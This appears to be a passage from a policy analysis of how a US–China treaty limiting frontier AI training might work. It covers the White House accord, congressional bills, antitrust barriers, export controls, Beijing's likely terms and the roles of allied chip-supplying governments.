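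The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to a national standard. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that managers fix any problems.

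In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies criticises the accord's wording. By law, the security agreements that the committee negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord states only that the signatories "believe each company should" adopt the controls, so nobody could prove they had broken it. It uses "will" for their promises to meet regularly and discuss standards. The official adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead.

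The accord also states that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass quite different tests. A treaty partner would find a more basic gap, since a company could follow all four layers and still train larger models as fast as it liked. The text does concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which gives Congress a starting point for legislation.

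### Proposals for federal law

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The draft behind the bill was more specific. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's strictest duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It subjected them to an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute in certain ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack, to the death or serious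 injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would generally let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal one, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The outline would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues.

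On the day Trahan published her outline, two Democrats and a Republican released one for the SAFE AI Act. The act would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That is closer to the power a treaty would require, but it is meant for emergencies and wouldn't set a standing limit.

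The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would halt training runs above 10²⁵ operations, about half what GPT-4 took, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence outright, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

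*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) takes a position between these. It opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for a law built on five principles. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

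His other two principles would directly slow development. Developers could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop the training or use of a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers such thresholds to compute caps but proposes no values for them. A foreign government would need those values before it could promise anything comparable.

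Anthropic has started with milder limits of its own. It bars new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days and has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

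On those figures, a mandatory 90-day wait could erase the American lead in two to four model generations, if each wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait. The loss would probably be smaller, since companies could work on the next model during the wait, using older models or no automated help. It would still be large enough to explain why Amodei pairs his domestic rules with controls on China.

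In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic itself of writing one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses. He also thinks companies have withheld full access from embedded evaluators to protect trade secrets. Companies would presumably be even more reluctant to admit inspectors who answered to a foreign government.

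### Why the laboratories can't simply agree

The leading companies could in principle agree to slow down without waiting for Congress. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal, whatever its benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models for six months, customers would get weaker products than competition would have given them. The companies would risk fines of up to $100 million and their executives up to ten years in prison, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

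Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One reason for this strictness is that joint restraint can delay improvements the public wants. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

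Competitors may still lobby together for regulation, and they have more freedom to share safety research and set technical standards. But in September Amodei called some of the coordination that would slow development most "legally challenging" and said it needs government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The government could give that support in two ways. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 for suppliers of medical equipment, but it is doubtful that the law could be used to slow an industry down. A statute that limited every company would be safer, because companies could comply without making an agreement with their competitors.

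### Protection from foreign rivals

A laboratory that accepts a limit can lose its lead if a rival buys more chips, trains on the laboratory's outputs, steals the model itself, or sells a cheaper model built outside the rules. The US government has some protection against each of these.

| Form of protection | What exists in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and a new rule on overseas data centres | Smuggling, and sales that Washington itself approves |
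| Action against unauthorised distillation | Mainly companies' terms of use and closed accounts | Hard to enforce against a developer in China |
| Security against model theft | Criminal law and the companies' own defences | No federal security standard for frontier models |
| Closed markets | Narrow bans, such as those on DeepSeek's app on some government devices | Little effect abroad or on files people have already downloaded |

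Export controls are the most developed form, but they have varied with the administration's wishes. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department tightened the controls, so a data centre abroad may now need a licence if it uses covered chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

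Congress is close to making the controls stricter and harder to relax. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict remote use of such chips. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make the sales ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China and then impose American controls on foreign companies.

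Theft is harder to control by licence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the parameters of American models. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful. Anthropic has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, which suggests that it is making a serious effort but started with many weaknesses. A limit on training would make theft more tempting, because a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer.

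The United States could close its market to AI services whose developers don't comply with the treaty. It could do this by extending the power that the Commerce Department used in January 2025 to ban certain Chinese and Russian software from new connected cars. Such a rule would protect American companies' sales at home, but customers elsewhere could still use the banned services.

### Bills that look at rules abroad

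The domestic safety bills, as described in published accounts, don't make American limits depend on equal limits elsewhere. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, comes closest to including a reciprocity clause. It would stop construction of new AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, including China, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

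This condition applies only to exports. A country could gain access to American chips by adopting safeguards, but the American moratorium would continue whether or not any country did. A treaty also needs to give American companies relief if foreign ones ignore the rules. The bill also has poor prospects. When it appeared, most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea of a moratorium, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

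The three chip bills are far more likely to pass, but as described they offer China nothing in exchange for restraint. Wiblin argues that stronger export controls would improve Washington's position if it sought a treaty, which is true as long as someone has the power to lift them. If Congress made the chip ban permanent, a president who wanted to trade chips for limits on Chinese laboratories would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. A clause that let the president relax the ban for countries under verified limits would preserve both the ban's protection and its bargaining power.

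### Companies, voters and the administration

The laboratories' support for pacing is real but mostly vague. Altman agreed with Amodei in September and promised to admit independent evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were raising money to grow at the same time. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of willingness than any endorsement, because the company gives something up by waiting. But the delay is much shorter than a limit lasting years, and shareholders in a listed company might be less patient.

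A treaty threatens chipmakers more than the present export controls do. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October. A cap on American AI training could reduce demand in its main market. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Match Act could hurt it even without a treaty.

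Nvidia has fought restrictions successfully before. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. That backing matters because a treaty would most need support from the White House.

Voters are much keener on limits than the administration is. An AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Wiblin cites a similar figure of 67 per cent, with 2 per cent saying it is too slow. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development, as do almost 80 per cent of Republicans. In an NBC exit poll after November's elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. These polls measure worry and support for domestic rules, so they don't show how many people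 would accept Chinese inspectors, or a slower American industry if they suspected China of cheating.

Many voters are also angry about electricity bills, noise and water use near data centres. After his party's losses, Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to back a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A voter who wants cheaper electricity may be satisfied if data centres pay for their own power, and would then have no particular reason to support a compute cap.

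Congress could impose limits on American companies against Trump's wishes, but it would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would take 11 Republican senators and, on Lau and colleagues' lowest count of the new Democratic House majority, 31 Republican representatives. Congress still could not negotiate with China in his place. With his support, the same limits would need only four Republican senators. His hostility to "globalist regulation" is therefore a bigger obstacle than the numbers in Congress, which makes his talk of joint guardrails with Xi important.

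### Do the leading companies want protection from competitors?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's essay as soon as it appeared. He argued that rules for frontier laboratories suit companies that can afford many lawyers, and that these companies would write the rules and shut everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei had ignored how to control the officials who could stop a model.

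Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, and the revenue threshold in the FRONTIER draft has a similar purpose. Most start-ups would therefore not be put at a disadvantage, but one that is about to challenge the leaders still could be. Suppose, for illustration, that audits and reports cost $20 million a year. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend 3.3 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. A capability ceiling could also favour the leaders, since nobody could displace them by building a much more capable system.

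Le Pogam overlooks Amodei's June essay when discussing the power of officials. Amodei would limit the government's power to block models to four kinds of risk and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't explain how that protection would work. The Commerce Department's unexplained order to Anthropic the same month suggests that the worry about officials' power is reasonable and applies to powers the government already has.

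Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their own carelessness, even when they have complied with the regulations. Both would cost Anthropic money, so they would be odd requests from a company that only wanted to keep competitors out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar and other critics who object that his plan is too weak and want a ban on AI that people can't control.

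The charge is more convincing when applied to protection from foreign models. Closing the American market to Chinese models would remove cheap competition at American customers' expense, and the leading laboratories would have reason to want that even if AI posed no danger. But as DuPont's part in the ozone agreement showed, a company can profit from a rule that also benefits everyone else, so the motive doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having. Drafters could separate the commercial motive from the safety purpose by making each protection end for countries that accept and keep the limits. If the companies still insisted on keeping Chinese models out after China had done so, it would be hard to see the ban as part of a safety treaty.

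## What China would need

The Chinese government has published a lot about how the world should govern AI, but it hasn't said on what terms it would limit its own laboratories. Anyone drafting a treaty has to infer those terms from speeches, trade disputes and the remarks of Chinese scholars, who sometimes state conditions that officials don't.

### What Beijing has said

The fullest recent official account of China's position is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also encouraged open source and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is close to his Commerce Ministry's wording about American chip controls. He compared AI to a horse that should gallop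 "with both speed and stability", and proposed no ceiling on what AI can do. Human control in this sense means that systems obey people, and a government can support that while its companies train ever larger models.

Beijing wants many countries to have a say in the rules. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, called the United Nations the main channel for AI governance and asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits for all countries" (Sun, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, 2026). China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places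 over five years.

A deal between the two leading countries fits awkwardly with all this. In June, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). But in May, another spokesperson had described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that need to improve governance together (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Beijing evidently accepts two-country talks, though it might still want the UN to endorse the result.

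Chinese officials and state media reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, which proposed slowing frontier AI in cooperation with China while continuing to deny China advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and said it was full of provisions to contain China. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The editorial objected to the provisions aimed at China, and Guo's quoted answer didn't address whether laboratories should slow down. These reactions are good evidence that Beijing would refuse Amodei's package, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse a slowdown without the chip restrictions.

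Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an essay the same weekend that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. According to KPBS, he cited American companies' models. China's security chief therefore already sees American frontier AI as a threat, which is one reason to want limits on it.

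### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined many tests into one index and compared when each country's models reached the same score. Amodei's November estimate of six to 12 months is similar, though it is one executive's judgement. Test comparisons like Epoch's cover only released models, so they miss any that laboratories keep for internal use. They also don't measure whether models perform equally well on unfamiliar work.

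The gap in computing power is larger and harder to measure. In Epoch's 2025 survey of known AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent. The survey is more than a year old and covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. It also counted clusters by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chipmaking, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He did not explain how he reached that estimate, and he was defending the export controls at the time.

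A close follower can expect to catch up partly because it doesn't have to discover what works. It can read the leader's papers, hire people who know the field and train on the leader's outputs (distillation). According to NDTV, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the results as its own. Beijing denies wrongdoing. In April, Guo called American accusations about the laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The Commerce Ministry later said that many AI companies use distillation.

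Better algorithms also help the country that is behind. A Chinese developer with a fifth of an American rival's compute could match the rival's current model once training became five times as efficient. That would take about 18 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and a little over eight months if tenfold. The eight-month figure is close to the lag Epoch measured, but this may be a coincidence, since China's compute was also growing.

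This only brings the follower to where the leader used to be. To catch up, the follower needs the leader to slow down or needs faster growth in compute. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to China's advantages in energy and critical raw materials in her introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng. If Chinese leaders expect those advantages to close the computing gap eventually, a treaty that freezes the gap would deny them that gain.

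### Equal ceilings and equal cuts

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. Governments could call any of the limits in the table fair.

| Rule | United States | China | US lead | Immediate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | None |
| Equal ceiling of 2 | 2 | 2 | None | US 8, China 0 |
| Both halve | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 | US 5, China 1 |
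| Equal ceiling of 5 | 5 | 2, may grow to 5 | 2.5 to 1, then none | US 5, China 0 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, with the US at 5 | 5 | 2, may grow to 3 | 2.5 to 1, then 1.7 to 1 | US 5, China 0 |

An equal ceiling of 2 units would at first require cuts only from the United States, although China would also give up future growth. Halving both countries' compute would reduce the absolute gap from 8 units to 4, but models tend to improve with each multiplication of compute, so the gap in capability might hardly change. China would have given up half its computing power and still be second. Under an equal ceiling of 5 units, China would catch up with the United States in about 16 months if its compute doubled every year.

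The table shows each country's total compute, whereas a cap like MIRI's limits the compute used in each training run. If no run could use more than 2 units, both countries could train models of the same size. The United States could do five such runs at once, or use the spare chips to serve customers, while China could do only one. The same cap would therefore apply to both countries but leave the United States with the larger industry. This looks like the most promising formula for a US-led treaty, but Chinese negotiators can also see the US advantage and would probably ask for something in return.

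The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a proud but weaker power can accept an unequal ratio. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, settled for 60 because the navy already took nearly a third of Japan's government budget and Japan would have fallen further behind in a race. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which left Japan dominant in its own waters.

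But Japanese resentment of the ratio grew. In 1930 a second treaty extended limits to smaller warships, on somewhat better terms for Japan, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same ceiling for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

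China would have less reason than Japan did to accept a ratio. Katō thought a race would widen Japan's gap with the United States, whereas Chinese models have been getting closer to American ones. Five to one would also be far worse for China than five to three was for Japan. The precedent is useful for its compensation, since Japan accepted a lower number in exchange for security close to home. The precedent also suggests that a ratio needs a schedule for revision, so that the weaker party has an alternative to leaving the treaty.

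### The terms Beijing might set

China has not presented any of these terms as a condition for limiting frontier AI. The second column of the table shows whether its officials have asked for each term in other settings, or whether the term is suggested by analysts or inferred from the logic of the bargain.

| Term | Basis as of December 2026 | A possible treaty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from chip controls | Documented demand; a Chinese scholar links it to AI cooperation | Licences that last as long as China complies |
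| Equal status | Documented demand for global AI governance; inferred for a compute cap | The same cap on each run, and shared control of the treaty body |
| Limits on US military and intelligence use | Documented calls for general rules on military AI; inferred as a condition | A written version of the Shenzhen understanding |
| Inspections that protect secrets | Inferred | Reports that state only whether a site is within the limit |
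| Freedom to publish open-weight models | Documented support for open source; inferred as a condition | Free publication below an agreed capability threshold |
| Assurance that Washington will stay | Inferred | Some benefits that China keeps if Washington leaves |

Beijing has asked for rules on military AI that would bind every country. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, urged the UN Security Council to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. State media have criticised the United States more directly. In October 2026 CCTV's programme *World Weekly* attacked the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" fighting force and recounted a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified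 its cargo. The programme is a fair guide to what Chinese diplomats might raise, though it isn't a negotiating position.

In the essay, Chen also accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to harvest Chinese data. Washington is very unlikely to let a treaty restrict its intelligence services, and Beijing would presumably protect its own just as firmly. A cap on training would still limit both countries' services indirectly if it covered government laboratories, because it would prevent the models they might use from being trained.

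Inspections and a chip register would worry China. Inspectors who read a developer's training code would learn how the developer works, and a data centre that serves companies may also serve the armed forces. A register of chips would reveal how well American export controls are working. It would also list any smuggled chips, so their owners would want a promise that Washington would not use the register to impose sanctions. Chinese researchers, for their part, argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Washington can easily read this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

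Open-weight publication matters to China commercially and diplomatically. Di compares open source to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", because it draws in foreign developers and poorer countries that American companies serve less well. He wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI. Di is a scholar stating his own view, but Xi also supports open source. A complete ban on publishing frontier models would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading laboratories mostly keep their models closed. China might accept a ban that applied only above a capability threshold, since the "hostile forces" Chen fears could download a Chinese model as easily as anyone else.

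The last term is important because of Washington's record. The AI channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on generalist diplomats, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The United States also has more chips. If both countries stopped large training runs and the treaty then collapsed, the United States could start again with five times as much compute as China in the illustrative case. Lizzi Lee, also of Asia Society, told KPBS that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. China would therefore want benefits it could keep, but the models of side payments suggest that concessions work best when the giver can withdraw them.

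### Chips and rare earths

China's best-documented demand is relief from chip controls. On 17 November 2026, the day after the United States extended its controls to chips rented abroad, China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington had "abused export controls" and departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry objected to the rule but did not offer to limit Chinese AI if Washington withdrew it.

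In September, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Export controls conflict with a treaty if their purpose is to keep China permanently behind, because China would then be promising to stay second and getting nothing in return. The conflict is smaller if the purpose is to prevent dangerous Chinese models, because a verified cap on training would partly achieve that. The United States could then sell China more chips at less risk. Some risk would remain, because China could use the extra chips to build larger models as soon as it left the treaty, or to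 run existing models on a larger scale, including for military purposes.

American chips may be losing their value as an inducement. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, but Bessent has seen "a paucity of orders" for it because China is trying to build its own chip industry. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested the more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. If he would allow that anyway, access to those chips is a weak reward for signing a treaty. Beijing might care more about chipmaking machines, which would support its plan for self-sufficiency. Washington has good reason to withhold them, because once China could make enough advanced chips, the United States could no longer punish a violation by cutting off supply.

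Rented computing is easier to withdraw than chips or machines, since the data centre can close the customer's account. November's rule restricts this access by requiring licences. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. HeadTopics gives the effective date as 19 November, so the period ends around 17 February 2027. Washington could later license data centres to serve Chinese companies that accept limits, and cancel the licences after a breach. China would gain computing power but still depend on American goodwill, so it would probably want other concessions too.

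China's leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. NDTV credits this leverage with forcing Trump to retreat from three-digit tariffs and blocking a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. Kyle Chan told NDTV that the American AI boom also depends on many data-centre components from China. If the United States is ahead in AI, it might require a concession from Beijing before accepting an equal ceiling. That concession could be a guaranteed supply of these goods, which China would deliver gradually and could stop if Washington cheated.

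Beijing has kept this leverage by renewing its trade concessions for short periods. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* gives the same date for the truce on rare earths. China separately suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, at first for a year. On 24 November it renewed the suspension only until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and it kept a ban on sales to American military users. The renewal came a week after the ministry's threat over rented chips, so the dispute hasn't ended the wider trade arrangement. But a treaty couldn't depend on two-month renewals, and China's leverage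 will shrink if the United States finds other suppliers.

### Who in China would have to agree

Foreign Ministry diplomats might negotiate the treaty, but the ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the bodies that would carry it out. In Asia Society's account, the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and approves generative AI services before public release. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans data centres. The police and state security ministries handle cyber threats. The armed forces have their own channel, including groups that watch for useful commercial breakthroughs.

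These chains meet only near the top. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the cyberspace system, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science policy and economic planning. He Lifeng, another vice premier, runs the trade talks with Washington. An official who can negotiate a deal exchanging tariff relief for minerals may therefore have no authority over a military laboratory. Only Xi could make commitments for all of them, so leaders' meetings are unusually important, but they don't ensure that anyone follows up.

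China also has no government body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Its nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that does not test models itself. Some members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate joint work with the US. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with developers as their American counterparts at CAISI do, or that they can test models under classified conditions.

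The lack of testers is a larger obstacle to a capability limit than to a compute cap. The NDRC already deals with data-centre infrastructure, so its officials could help count chips. But China would have to give some institution new powers before it could certify that a model lacks a forbidden ability. It could start from the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, which grades risks and covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

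### Would China join?

China has strong reasons to sign a treaty that sets an equal ceiling on the largest training runs. The ceiling would stop the country with more compute from extending its lead, and China would lose little that it already has. Chinese leaders also seem less committed to superintelligence than American laboratories are. Arcesati describes their approach as more pragmatic, with an emphasis on using AI in particular industries. The ceiling would not affect most of that work.

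Concern about losing control of AI is also respectable in China. In his July speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of the country's most prominent computer scientists, have signed international statements on red lines for AI. The CCTV programme broadcast Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, arguing that rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over. None of this commits the government to a limit, but a Chinese leader who wanted one could use these arguments to justify it.

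China's government may object that a limit on AI would slow economic development, even if the limit exempts most applications. Sun said that China aims to enter a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, and Xi calls AI a new engine of the world economy. The government may also think it would benefit from waiting. Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, in which case China could catch up without conceding anything. China has also already used rare earths to win concessions from Washington without having to restrain its AI.

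Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that produces technical exchanges and narrow measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. The process would start with cyber and biological misuse and reach loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario. This forecast is reasonable, since neither the US nor China has decided who should test its own models. A serious accident could speed up the process, but the two governments would still have to create the missing institutions.

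China's answer probably depends on which treaty the United States offers. Beijing could plausibly accept an equal cap on training runs with some relief from chip controls. A freeze that kept the American lead and left the current controls in place would give it almost nothing it has asked for. Beijing might prefer waiting to even the better offer, depending heavily on the prospects for Chinese chipmaking. If it expects to produce enough good chips of its own within a few years, it has little reason to accept limits on its laboratories in exchange for American chips.

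## What allies, chip suppliers and other governments would need

Even a cap that suited both Washington and Beijing would depend on governments that neither controls. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the most advanced chips, or the memory, materials and machines that chipmakers need. A laboratory could also try to escape the cap by using a data centre in a country that hadn't signed. These governments would have to pass laws and turn away customers for a treaty designed mostly by two other countries, so they would want something in return.

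### Who controls what

The United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain in 2024, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). The table shows what each country or group brings to a treaty. Its last two columns are mostly inferences from each country's position, since few of these governments have published terms.

| Government | What it controls | What limits could cost it | What it could ask for |
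|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips | Sales to China, about 20 per cent of ASML's expected 2026 revenue | A say over which machines the rules cover |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to O'Keefe | Chip orders, and part of the reason other countries have to defend it | Security assurances and a role in the treaty |
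| South Korea | Two of the three main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need | Memory sales | Lasting American licences for its companies' factories in China |
| Japan | About half of the world's chip materials and 30 per cent of its chipmaking equipment, on estimates from the early 2020s | Sales to Chinese chipmakers | The same rules for Dutch and American suppliers |
| United Kingdom, France and Canada | Google DeepMind's headquarters, Mistral and Cohere, and leading researchers; all countries except the US and China had about 10 per cent of known AI computing power in 2025 | Room for their own laboratories to catch up | Guaranteed access to models, and early access for their testers |
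| Gulf states | Energy and sites for data centres, including a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Income from hosting large training runs | Chip licences and the right to host permitted work |
| India | A market of about 1.4 billion people, and many engineers | The freedom to build a frontier model later | Cheap access, chips and an equal vote |

Market share is a poor guide to bargaining power. The Netherlands has a lot of it because no other country can supply machines like ASML's. South Korea has less than its share of the memory market suggests, because the third main producer, Micron, is American. But ASML also depends on American parts, which gives Washington a way to block sales that the Dutch government would allow.

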